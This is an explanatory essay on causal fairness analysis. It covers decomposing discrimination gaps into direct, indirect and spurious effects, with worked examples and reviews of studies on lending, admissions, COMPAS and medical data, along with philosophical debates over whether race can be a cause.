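- A total measured in one population may not hold in another.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose a university considers whether applicants have passed an advanced mathematics exam, and admits them at these rates:

| | Passed the exam | Did not pass | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group: share of applicants | 80% | 20% | 100% |
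| Protected group: admitted | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Comparison group: share of applicants | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Comparison group: admitted | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The risk difference is zero, and so is the total effect if group membership has no common cause with exam results or admission. But if the university had treated the protected group like the comparison group, it would have admitted 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% of them. The natural direct effect is therefore 12 percentage points against the protected group, or 120 lost places for every 1,000 of its applicants, and the group's better exam results exactly offset this loss.

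Direct and indirect effects can cancel completely even for each individual. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company where women do their jobs better than men, but the executive who sets salaries favours men by just enough to offset the difference. Every woman earns what she would have earned as a man. The company would therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. Yet each woman earns less than a man who performs as well as she does.

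In another of their examples, the effects that cancel are indirect and spurious. A firm hires accountants on a test score alone. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older applicants score higher than younger ones, but the female applicants are younger because women tend to leave the profession earlier. As a result, the two sexes have the same scores and hiring rate. The risk difference is zero because an indirect effect of 14 points in women's favour cancels a spurious effect of 14 points against them. Plečko and Bareinboim would accept this if women leave for careers they prefer, but not if something drives them out. The decomposition can't show which is true, but it gives the analyst a reason to find out.

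Direct, indirect and spurious effects would rarely cancel exactly by chance, but programmers often train models to make the risk difference zero. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in linear models where the strengths of the arrows are random, the most accurate linear predictor with a risk difference of zero will almost never have direct, indirect and spurious effects that are all zero. In at least three-quarters of the models, one or more of these effects will exceed a threshold that depends on the number of variables and could be small. They also applied three standard methods of equalising rates to the COMPAS data on reoffending. All three substantially reduced the overall gap, but none removed all the separate effects.

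Effects can still cancel after the total is divided by mechanism. The natural direct effect is an average over people, so it was zero at the startup that favoured younger men and older women. Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure therefore repeats its tests within subgroups when they detect nothing overall.

### Two lenders with the same gap

Suppose two lenders each approve 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. At both, 80% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants live in favoured zip codes. The first lender's staff mark down Black applicants and ignore addresses. The second lender scores addresses and never learns anyone's race. Their approval rates are:

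| | White, favoured zip code | White, other zip code | Black, favoured zip code | Black, other zip code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased staff | 60% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Zip-code rule | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |

The risk difference is 15 percentage points at both lenders, but the whole gap is a direct effect at the first and an indirect effect at the second.

This is a reason to look beyond the four counts, but not yet a reason to draw a causal graph. Anyone with the zip codes could compare applicants within each area and find a 15-point gap at one lender and none at the other. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a similar pair of universities, each with a 14-point gap in favour of men. One admits 10% of arts applicants and 80% of science applicants, whatever their gender, and more men apply to science. The other admits 24% of men and 10% of women, regardless of department. A table of admissions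 by department would show which university was which. The analyst needs causal assumptions to interpret such tables, for example to decide whether zip codes transmit an effect of race or merely share a cause with it.

### Which legal claim fits

The lender with biased staff could face a claim of disparate treatment, and the lender with the zip-code rule could face one of disparate impact. This difference can now decide a US lending case, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule excludes disparate-impact claims.

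In their tutorial on the subject, Plečko and Bareinboim quote US Supreme Court rulings that make causation part of both disparate treatment and disparate impact claims. An employee who alleges disparate treatment by age must prove that age was the "but-for" cause of the decision, meaning that the employer would have decided differently if not for the employee's age. Someone who relies on a statistical disparity to allege disparate impact must identify a policy that caused that disparity.

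The natural direct effect corresponds fairly well to a claim of disparate treatment, except that it is an average and the claim may concern one person. The natural indirect effect corresponds less closely to disparate impact. A court wants to know what the policy did, so it should compare the gap with the policy to the gap without it. Nobody's race changes in that comparison. Both approaches give 15 points for the lender with the zip-code rule, but they give different results for the lender that was stricter in the north. Religion had no effect along any path there, so the indirect effect is zero, yet the regional rule produced the whole 18-point gap. A claimant in that case would need an estimate of the rule's effect.

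### Which remedy works

Removing race from the loan files would close the gap at the first lender, provided the staff had no other clue to an applicant's race, but it would not change the gap at the second. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about predictive models that leave out the protected attribute.

That is right if the rest of the decision rule stays the same, but a model trained on old decisions can turn one kind of effect into the other. Suppose the first lender has equal numbers of Black and white applicants and replaces its staff with a model that knows only zip codes. The staff had approved about 54% of all applicants from favoured zip codes and 49% of the others, because a larger share of the applicants from favoured areas were white. A model that reproduced these rates would reduce the racial gap from 15 points to about 1.5. The remaining gap would run entirely through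 zip codes, which the lender had never used.

Suppose the university with equal admission rates hides applicants' group membership from its staff, who then admit everyone at the rates they used for the comparison group. The direct effect disappears, and the university now admits 72% of the protected group and 60% of the comparison group. A regulator who monitored only the risk difference would see it move from zero to -12 percentage points and might conclude that the reform had introduced discrimination.

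### Taking a result to another population

Suppose the university also admits students in another region, using its original rules, and half of each group there has passed the exam. It would admit 60% of the comparison group, as before, but only 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% of the protected group. The risk difference would be 15 points in this region and zero in the first, although the university treats people the same way in both regions.

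Pearl's argument that direct effects carry over better than total effects holds here for the controlled direct effects. In both regions, they are 10 points among people who passed the exam and 20 among those who did not. The natural direct effect depends on the protected group's exam results, so it rises from 12 points in one region to 15 in the other. An analyst who wants results that apply elsewhere should report the controlled direct effect at each level of the qualification. Even these effects carry over only if the university keeps its rules, which is a riskier assumption than the one in Pearl's example, that a pill has the same biological effect in different countries.

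Pearl also explains when the total effect is the right one to measure. In the example of the drug that leads patients to take aspirin, doctors need the total effect to know how much the drug would help a population that goes on taking aspirin as it does now. They need the direct effects, with and without aspirin, to decide whether to encourage its use. By the same reasoning, the total effect is the right measure of how much race disadvantages people under present conditions.

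### Injustice inside the mediators

The main danger of dividing a gap is that the part labelled "explained" may result from earlier discrimination. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) argue that characteristics such as education and work history can "bake in" the decisions of other people and institutions. They quote the sociologists Small and Pager, who object that economists' standard models cover only discrimination in which an individual decides to treat people differently. Comparing Black and white workers with the same schooling at Duke Power would have shown no discrimination, because the company's diploma requirement treated such workers alike.

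Bohren and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking real hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs. An earlier study by Pager had found that employers were less likely to advance Black applicants than equally qualified white ones. Bohren and colleagues used its results to work out how much experience each group would have gained, and produced three sets of résumés that were otherwise similar:

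| Set | Names | Work experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | distinctively white | typical of white applicants |
| B | distinctively Black | typical of white applicants |
| C | distinctively Black | typical of Black applicants, given earlier discrimination |

The direct effect of the names, measured by the difference between sets A and B, was small and not statistically significant. The difference between A and C was about 20% of a standard deviation in the managers' ratings of how likely they were to hire the applicant. Almost all of this difference therefore came from work experience, even though the researchers had told the managers how discrimination had produced the gap in experience. An analyst who accepted experience as a justification would have reported almost no discrimination, and an employer who removed names from résumés would have removed little of the difference.

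The published version, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), describes two field experiments. In one, racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, who then had less chance to gain the experience that later employers rewarded. In the other, differences in how recommendation letters described men and women led to unequal hiring in science and technology.

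Discrimination can cause differences in effort, which most people would accept as a reason for unequal pay. In a laboratory experiment in the 2022 paper, participants from two randomly chosen groups decided how hard to work, and two companies paid them for their effort. One company paid one group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this worked less, so they also earned less from the other company, even though it paid both groups by the same rule.

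Measuring only direct discrimination can also miss large amounts outside the laboratory. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) uses the method of Bohren and colleagues to estimate racial discrimination in earnings among participants in a programme. It puts direct discrimination at $2,230 a year and total discrimination at $3,740, so a study of direct discrimination alone would have missed about two-fifths of the total. The estimate of the total assumes that the groups had the same potential earnings before they were born. Someone who rejected that assumption, or who thought that some of the later differences between the groups were fair, would get a smaller total.

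### Judging by outcomes

Other critics doubt that anyone can sort causal paths into fair and unfair without first deciding what outcomes would be fair. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) illustrates this with Jamal, a Black student who has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school and applies for a job. To remove the unfair effects of race, an analyst must compare him with a white counterpart, Greg, but there are several candidates:

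- a Greg at the same school with the same 3.7 average
- a Greg at the same school with 3.9, adjusted for the school's racial gap in grades
- a Greg at a nearby, mostly white school with 3.82, adjusted for the national gap

All the gaps are equally real, so the facts do not determine which version of Greg to use. The essay argues that people choose the version whose results match what they already think is just, and that they reclassify the causal paths if the results look wrong. It recommends starting with the outcomes that a racially just procedure would produce.

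This criticism is powerful against elaborate adjustments, and it helps explain why researchers disagree about mediators such as marital status and zip code. It is less convincing about direct discrimination. Most people would not need to see approval rates to object to a loan officer who marks down Black applicants. Similarly, anyone who objects to the university with equal admission rates must have a reason other than its overall outcomes. A critic could reply that a just procedure would admit equally qualified people at equal rates, but checking that requires grouping applicants by qualification.

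People who judge by outcomes also have more reason to use the risk difference than the total causal effect. According to the essay, whether the health gap between Black and white Americans is unjust does not depend on what Black people's health "would have" been in some hypothetical world. If so, it makes no difference whether part of the gap is spurious, yet the total effect would leave that part out.

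### Simple evidence and the burden of proof

Leaving the risk difference whole also has practical advantages. Carey and Wu note that group rates are fairly simple to measure and usually require no assumptions about how the data are distributed. By contrast, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) points out that path-specific methods assume a causal graph. Two experts who disagree about whether zip code is a mediator can still agree on the risk difference. The risk difference has this advantage only as a description, because calling it the total effect assumes that the attribute and the decision have no common cause.

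Carey and Wu also report a common criticism of equal rates, that they permit laziness. An employer could choose men carefully and women at random. If half of each sex were qualified, the employer might hire every qualified man, no unqualified men and a random half of the women. The hiring rate would be 50% for both sexes. Splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts would not necessarily expose this employer. The hiring rate is 50 points lower for qualified women than for qualified men, and 50 points higher for unqualified women than for unqualified men. These gaps cancel, so the natural direct effect is also zero. The difference in treatment shows up only when men and women are compared separately at each level of qualification.

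In court, an unexplained gap can be enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, as in *Essop*. If courts demanded a decomposition at that stage, claimants would need data on mediators that usually only the employer has, and employers with poor records would be harder to sue. It makes more sense to require the employer to explain the gap, using a decomposition if that helps. This argument concerns who should do the analysis and when, so the effect can still be divided later in the case. The argument does not apply to the university with equal admission rates, because there is no overall gap to explain. A rejected applicant there would have to show unequal treatment directly.

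### Where the two sides differ

Critics who object to calling part of a gap "explained" often divide the gap too. Bohren and colleagues calculate systemic discrimination by subtracting direct discrimination from the total, and describe the method as a Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. In the résumé experiment, a conventional analyst could do the same subtraction and get the same numbers, but call the larger part "explained by experience" rather than systemic discrimination.

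Much of the disagreement is about when to start treating people as equally qualified. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study whether doctors are equally likely to recommend cancer screening to Black and white patients. A nurse first takes each patient's history and writes a file for the doctor. The economists hold different things equal and reach different conclusions:

| What the economist holds equal | How often doctors recommend screening to white patients, compared with Black patients |
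|---|---|
| The nurse's file | somewhat less often |
| The history that patients give the nurse | slightly more often |
| Whether the patient has cancer | much more often |

The nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language, which affects the second comparison but not the first. The third comparison also includes the effect of missing information, since Black patients are less likely to know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer. None of the economists has made a mistake. The doctors slightly favour Black patients over white patients with the same file, but the health system as a whole puts Black patients at a serious disadvantage.

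Bohren and colleagues let the researcher choose the starting point. One option is to treat everyone as equally qualified, which sets the starting point before any differences between the groups arose. Total discrimination is then the overall gap between the groups, which for a yes-or-no decision is the risk difference. Measuring discrimination by the risk difference therefore implies that no existing difference between the groups can justify unequal results.

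Not everyone who studies systemic discrimination would go that far. *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) argues that the injustice lies in how differences between groups arose, not in their existence. On that view, someone has to investigate the history of each mediator, and neither the risk difference nor a list of "explanatory" attributes can replace that work.

The sides also disagree about what later decision-makers owe to people whom others have treated unfairly. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic theory, describes a case in which women face discrimination at one stage and equal treatment at the next. The equal treatment counts as systemic discrimination, because the overall result would have been fair only if the second stage had favoured women. Someone who thinks an employer's only duty is to treat equally qualified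 applicants alike will reject that conclusion and look at the direct effect.

A reader can accept the total effect as a measure of discrimination without blaming the last employer. Bohren and colleagues suggest that large systemic discrimination may require policies for the whole system, since informing individual decision-makers did little to reduce it in their experiments. If earlier employers denied Black applicants the chance to gain experience, a government could act against those employers or pay for training. The total effect would show the size of the inequality, and the separate direct and indirect effects would show that anonymous résumés were not the right remedy.

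## How far the split depends on the assumed graph and the data

Separating direct from indirect effects is useful only if analysts can estimate them reliably, and results from the Adult census data give some reason to doubt that they can. Zhang and colleagues estimated the direct effect of sex on the chance of a high income at 2.5 percentage points. Ten years later, Berarducci and colleagues used a revised version of the data and estimated it at about 16 points of a total gap of about 19. In another analysis in the same paper, the direct effect was half a point in women's favour.

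### Why the Adult estimates conflict

| | Zhang and colleagues | Berarducci and colleagues, with education | Berarducci and colleagues, with relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of sex | 2.5 points | about 16 points | -0.5 points |
| Mediators | marital status, education, occupation and others | weekly hours | weekly hours, occupation |
| Confounders of sex and income | none | education | relationship, native country |
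| Source of the graph | mostly learned by software | template filled in by hand | template filled in by hand |

Marital status is probably the main reason for the conflict. Zhang and colleagues included it and found that 17.5 points of the effect passed through it. The 16-point estimate compares men and women with the same education and similar working hours, whether or not they are married. Any influence of sex through marriage or occupation therefore counts as direct. The last column includes marital status through the variable "relationship", but treats it as a confounder, so almost the whole gap counts as spurious. Berarducci and colleagues treated "relationship" as a mediator when they studied race in the same data.

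The papers also coded their variables differently. Zhang and colleagues reduced every variable to two values, so people in the same education category could have very different qualifications. Berarducci and colleagues kept sixteen levels of education and put working hours into 20-hour bands. To avoid empty categories, they added imaginary cases to the data, which pulls the rates in small categories towards 50%. This may be why the total gap is 19 points in one of their analyses and 17.4 in the other, which divided people into many more categories. The risk difference itself does not depend on the choice of mediators.

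The results also depend on how the protected attribute is coded. For race, Berarducci and colleagues compared each of two protected groups with each of three others. The six total effects ranged from -12.6 to 9.5 percentage points but averaged only 0.6.

The data may also distort the split. An effect of 17.5 points through a variable with two values requires men and women to differ by at least 17.5 points in how often they have each value. But men and women mostly marry each other, so similar shares of both are married in the general population. The large difference in the Adult data is probably due to who is in the dataset, which may, for example, leave out many married women without paid work. If so, some of the effect "through marital status" is selection bias, which none of the three graphs represents.

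### Mediators left out

A direct effect is whatever remains after an analyst accounts for the recorded mediators. Suppose a bank ignores race and approves 10% of applicants with a low income and a short credit history. A high income adds 40 percentage points to the approval rate, and a long credit history adds 30. Among white applicants, 60% have a high income and 70% have a long credit history. Among Black applicants, both figures are 40%. Within each racial group, income and credit history are unrelated.

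An analyst who records income but not credit history will see these approval rates:

| | High income | Low income | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 71% | 31% | 55% |
| Black applicants | 62% | 22% | 38% |

White applicants do 9 points better at each income level, so the analyst will divide the 17-point gap into a direct effect of 9 points and an indirect effect of 8, but the true direct effect is zero. The 9 points are the 30-point difference between the groups in the share of applicants with a long history, multiplied by the 30 points that a long history adds. A larger sample would not reduce this error.

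The same problem affects *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes*, which used a national survey of US students. Among 14,600 students, those with an ADHD diagnosis had lower grades in science, technology, engineering and mathematics by 0.67 standard deviations. The study divided this gap as follows:

| Part | Standard deviations of grades | Uncertainty (one standard deviation of the estimate) |
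|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Indirect | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Spurious | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The only mediators were three mathematics courses and membership of a science club or study group. The direct effect therefore includes effects through anything else that ADHD changes, such as how teachers see a student or how easily the student can concentrate on homework. The study suggests stigma and schools' responses to the diagnosis as possible explanations, but says that unmeasured mediators may account for part of the effect. The study is therefore weak evidence that schools treat students worse because of a diagnosis.

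Some of the difference counted as spurious may also belong to the indirect effect. The study treats ninth-grade students' educational expectations as a confounder, which assumes that ADHD does not affect them. But many children are diagnosed years earlier, and difficulties at school could well lower their expectations, which would make those expectations a mediator.

Hidden common causes of a mediator and the outcome are a separate source of error. Of the students with ADHD, 9.5% were taking pre-calculus, compared with 25.4% of the others. If ADHD makes it harder to reach that course, the students with ADHD who do reach it may be unusually diligent. Comparing students within the course would then understate the direct effect, just as adjusting for qualifications gave a misleading result in the earlier example of applicants with unrecorded ability.

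### Graphs learned from data

Zhang and colleagues obtained most of their graph with the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works roughly like this:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are statistically unrelated once some set of the other variables is held fixed.
3. Use the pattern of these results to give the remaining links a direction where possible.

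Independence tests often cannot determine which way an arrow points. The graphs race → zip code → loan and race ← zip code → loan both imply that race and the loan are unrelated among people with the same zip code, so the tests cannot distinguish them. An analyst can add knowledge about time, as Zhang and colleagues did. In small samples, an algorithm that builds the graph from these tests can also delete a real but weak link because the test fails to detect it. If it deletes the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision, the estimated direct effect is exactly zero.

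*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) checked whether data generated from learned graphs resembled the original data. It reports a 40% success rate for PC on the Adult dataset and significantly better results for two other algorithms. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) found that even slight differences between graphs could significantly affect conclusions about discrimination.

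The assumed graph can greatly change the split. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) derived a graph from the COMPAS data on reoffending using FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and then edited it using background knowledge. Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than everyone else to get a risk score above 5 out of 10. The final graph had no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were zero by assumption and the whole gap was counted as spurious.

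Plečko and Bareinboim's template instead attributed most of the gap in COMPAS predictions to direct and indirect effects of race. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) also assumed that race could affect criminal records. It estimated that white people's high-risk rate was only 2.6 percentage points lower than the whole population's rate would be if everyone were white, and attributed about 85% of this spurious difference to age. These analyses did not all compare the same groups, but that is unlikely to explain why one found no causal effect of race.

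The learned graph is hard to believe because it implies that race has no influence on a person's charges or number of previous offences. Rho and colleagues themselves give the example of a judge whose racial bias affects criminal records. They add that a spurious effect on a risk score can still be unfair. However, someone defending COMPAS could cite the graph as evidence that race has no causal effect on the score.

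Researchers have also asked AI models to propose graphs. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. In their reference graph, sex affects scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume. They ran GPT-4o-mini, an old model, five times with each of three prompting methods. In 12 of the 15 runs, the proposed graph led to a different conclusion from the reference graph about whether sex affects the score. The method whose graphs were most accurate overall got this wrong in all five runs, mostly because it left out the arrows from sex. A newer model might do better, but an analyst would still have to check the paths that matter, because a graph can be accurate overall and still lack one of them.

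### What 299 patients can show

Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *FairCauseSyn*, examined the effect of sex on death among 299 people with heart failure. They wanted to generate synthetic medical records with similar properties, so they first decomposed the gap in the real ones. In percentage points, the formula with the reverse indirect effect gives

total gap = direct - reverse indirect - spurious = -4.77 - (-4.72) - 1.16 = -1.21

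The direct and indirect effects almost cancel, so the total gap is near zero. In the synthetic records, the direct effect was similar, at -4.3 points, but the indirect effect almost disappeared, making the total gap four times as large. An analyst who checked only the direct effect would have missed the change.

Nagesh and colleagues interpret the direct effect in the real records as disparate treatment of male patients. But the outcome was death rather than a decision, so the effect could be biological. One of their mediators was the length of follow-up, which ended early for patients who died. Because the outcome affects this mediator, adjusting for it can distort the split between direct and indirect effects.

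The sample of 299 patients is also very small for this purpose. The total gap has a standard deviation of 5.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about -12 to 9, yet the study reports a standard deviation of only 0.3 points for the direct effect. That precision seems implausible when the total, which needs only four counts, is so uncertain. Nine mediators with two values each would have 512 combinations, more than the number of patients, so the software has to estimate most of the comparisons with a statistical model. The 0.3 points may reflect little more than variation between runs of that model.

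Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, returned to the same patients with two graphs. One came from a medical expert and published research, and the other from FCI:

| | Expert's graph | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | -6.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Indirect effect | -4.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard deviations of these estimates | above 39 points | below 10 points |

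Both effects changed sign, though neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero. FCI found only 7 of the 27 connections in the expert's graph. Its graph kept just one mediator, ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Every other mediator became a confounder, which would mean that diabetes or smoking shares a cause with the patient's sex. The learned graph gives more precise estimates, perhaps because it has fewer mediators, but it is less plausible. But the expert's graph contains loops, which the method does not allow.

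### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst works out how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change a conclusion. At the bank, an omitted mediator could explain the 9-point "direct" effect if the difference between the groups in the share of people who had it, multiplied by its effect on approval, came to 9 points. A 30-point difference and a 30-point effect would be enough, as would 15 and 60. Anyone who knows the bank considers credit history would find this quite plausible and ask for the missing data.

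In a more formal check for confounders, the ADHD study found that a hidden confounder would have to explain at least 14.2% of the remaining variation in both diagnosis and grades to reduce the estimated effect to zero. By comparison, sex explained 1.7% of the variation in diagnosis, more than any other recorded confounder, and family background explained 7.8% of the variation in grades. A single hidden confounder about as strong as these would therefore not reduce the estimated effect to zero. Dropping the students with the most extreme chances of a diagnosis changed the estimates by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

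Such an analysis is easy to add because it needs no new data and leaves the original estimate unchanged, but it addresses only the error it models. The calculation in the ADHD study concerned common causes of diagnosis and grades, so it does not show how much of the direct effect passes through omitted mediators, or how the results would change if diligence affected both course choice and grades. The analyst also has to judge how strong an unseen influence could be, and several weak influences could together exceed the threshold.

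### Bounds in place of a single number

An analyst can report the range of effects that would be possible if hidden common causes existed, instead of assuming that there are none. This is called partial identification. Rho and colleagues represent each hidden cause by a variable with a limited number of values, and prove that this is enough to reproduce both the data and the effect of interest. Their software samples thousands of models that fit the data and the graph, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of those effects.

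For COMPAS, these were the contributions to gaps in the rate of high scores, in percentage points, with signs arranged so that the parts add up to the gap:

| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants minus others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | -20.2 | -45.1 to -3.3 | -11.1 to -3.5 | -26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men minus women | 6.3 | 0 | -2.0 to 16.6 | -12.8 to 15.2 |

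The interval for the direct effect of age is almost 42 points wide, but it excludes zero, so the data support a direct effect that lowers older people's scores. For sex, neither interval establishes the direction of the effect. The interval for race is only about 4 points wide because the assumed graph sets the other two effects to zero. This interval accounts for chance and for hidden causes within that graph, but not for the possibility that the graph is wrong.

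Bounds make it harder to overstate what the data show, but they are often too wide to settle a case. These intervals leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models, so they are not worst-case limits, and which models are left out depends partly on how the software samples. Rho and colleagues reduced every variable to two values, but each hidden cause still needed 17 values for race and 65 for sex. This two-value coding puts a defendant with three previous offences in the same category as one with twenty, so differences within a category can end up in the wrong part of the decomposition.

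### Reporting several graphs

The heart-failure audit shows why it helps to repeat an analysis with different graphs. A reader who saw the results from only one of the two graphs might have believed the sign of the direct effect. An effect that keeps its sign and rough size under every plausible graph deserves more confidence, though all the graphs could still leave out the same mediator.

The graphs must be plausible. Averaging the three direct effects in the Adult data would give a meaningless 6 points, because one of the graphs makes being a husband or wife a confounder of sex and income. Analysts could also choose graphs until they got the result they wanted, so they should list the candidates before calculating any effects. Rho and colleagues' method can combine several candidate graphs, although they used only one for each attribute in the COMPAS analysis. *Causally Fair Generation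 with Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still lists sensitivity to uncertainty about the causal graph as future work.

Designers of predictive models can try to make a model fair under a set of possible graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) tested this on artificial data with 10 variables, learning the set of graphs from the data. Average unfairness was 0.26 for a model using every variable and about 0.08 for the models designed this way. These models predicted less accurately, since a designer who does not know which variables the protected attribute affects may have to leave out some that are harmless.

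An analyst may not need the whole graph to claim direct discrimination. *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (2024) focuses on the variables that directly cause the decision, so the analyst doesn't have to work out, for example, whether income affects where people live. But in the bank example, an analyst without the credit histories would still wrongly find a direct effect of race.

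## Whether a protected attribute can be a cause

Total, direct and indirect effects all depend on what would happen if someone's race or sex were different. Some statisticians, legal scholars and philosophers doubt that this question has an answer. If they are right, better causal graphs and larger samples would not help, because there would be no effect to estimate.

Suppose the employer with the 20-point hiring gap has Black and white applicants who apply on paper, and the qualification is a high school diploma, which a larger share of the white applicants have. The employer's hiring rate among applicants with a diploma is 10 points higher for white applicants, and it hires Black and white applicants without a diploma at the same rate. If race can be a cause, 4 of the 20 points are a direct effect of race and the other 16 are an indirect effect through the diploma.

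### "No causation without manipulation"

The slogan "no causation without manipulation" comes from the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) explains that, in their framework, the effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers assign the treatment at random and compare averages. But the definition requires that the same person could have been treated or untreated. A patient who took a drug could have gone without it, but a Black applicant could not have been white when the employer read the application. Holland therefore held that a statement about the "effect" of such an attribute describes only an association.

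Anyone who imagines changing a job applicant's race must also say when the change happens. If the applicant had been white since birth, they would probably have gone to a different school and might never have applied for this job. If they became white on the morning of the application, their past would no longer make sense. Kohler-Hausmann compares this with asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected ridership on the Washington Metro. Clinton could not have taken office that day unless the election had gone differently, so answering the question requires imagining changes to much more than the inauguration.

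On Holland's view, the 20-point risk difference is still a correct description, but the total, direct and indirect effects of race are meaningless. Both arrows from race disappear from the graph. The arrow from the diploma to the job remains, because a person can finish school or leave early. If nothing else affects both the diploma and hiring, a diploma raises the chance of being hired by 40 points for white applicants and 30 points for Black applicants. An analyst could therefore report that the employer rewards a diploma less when the applicant is Black, without calling race a cause.

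### Race and sex as social positions

Kohler-Hausmann's deeper objection would remain even if researchers could change a person's race. The causal model treats race as a trait that someone could swap while staying otherwise the same. Academics now widely hold that slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories, and that skin colour matters because it marks which category a person belongs to. Kohler-Hausmann compares isolating the effect of race to isolating the effect on a country of being Germany instead of Uruguay. A researcher who took away each country's history, institutions, culture and language would have nothing left to compare.

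The same history explains why racial discrimination is a special wrong. An employer who rejects people with freckles is irrational and perhaps unkind, but freckles do not determine where people live or which schools they attend. For Kohler-Hausmann, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so doing so requires an account of what the category is and what would be fair given that.

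An employer may value the same diploma less when the applicant is Black, because segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. The direct effect of 4 points would then include the employer's beliefs about schools as well as any dislike of Black people. Naming a well-known, mostly white school on every application would not solve this, because the employer might make different assumptions about how a Black student got in.

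Kohler-Hausmann also rejects the idea that disparate treatment is caused by race alone and disparate impact by something that merely correlates with race. If unequal schooling is part of what race is in America, the indirect effect of 16 points is as much about race as the direct effect of 4 points.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to sex and to modularity, the assumption that makes the split into direct and indirect effects possible. A causal graph is modular if an analyst can change one arrow without changing the others. The natural direct effect relies on this because it is the effect of changing how an employer treats people while keeping their mediators the same.

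They use religion to show how modularity can fail. A graph might have arrows from being Catholic to attending Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible, and from all three to some decision. To find the direct effect, the analyst would have to imagine Catholicism without Mass or the Pope, which would be a different religion. These beliefs and practices are part of Catholicism, as hydrogen is part of water, not effects of it.

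In the Berkeley admissions example, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that part of being a woman, as a social position, is that people regard mathematics as a subject for men. If so, the choice of department is not a mediator separate from sex, and the causal graph cannot divide the admissions gap into direct and indirect effects.

They also question whether a direct effect measures what the law forbids. The main US employment statute covers decisions in which race or sex was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated them. An employer who was hostile to an applicant's race, but would have rejected that person anyway, could violate this rule even though the direct effect was zero.

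The modularity argument is stronger against some effects than others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, as a Catholic who never goes to Mass does. The 4-point effect requires only individual changes, in which the employer treats one of today's Black applicants as it treats white applicants, while race keeps its present meaning everywhere else.

Changing the diplomas first gives a direct effect of 8 points, the gap that would remain if Black applicants earned diplomas at the white rate. This figure is harder to defend, because we can't assume this employer would keep its present hiring rates. Employers might interpret race and schooling differently in a society where the two were no longer correlated.

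### Changing perceptions or parts of race

James Greiner and Donald Rubin answered the original objection in 2011 by defining the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race. They would ask how an employer would decide if it perceived the same application as coming from a white person. This treatment occurs at a definite time, when the employer first perceives the applicant's race, so the analyst can hold equal anything that came before it. Gaebler and colleagues applied this approach to prosecutors.

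The timing can matter in court. In *United States v. Johnson*, a 2015 case about policing in Alamance County, North Carolina, the government's expert analysed records of 20,059 traffic stops. According to Kohler-Hausmann, the judge objected that the expert had not controlled for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the police. But officers see that behaviour after seeing the driver, and their view of the driver's ethnicity may affect both how the stop unfolds and what they write down. Controlling for the behaviour could therefore hide discrimination, by Greiner and Rubin's reasoning.

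This is now the predominant approach to the causal effects of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. The approach preserves the employer's direct effect of 4 points but not the indirect effect of 16. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) points out that the employer's perception of applicants cannot explain how they got their qualifications.

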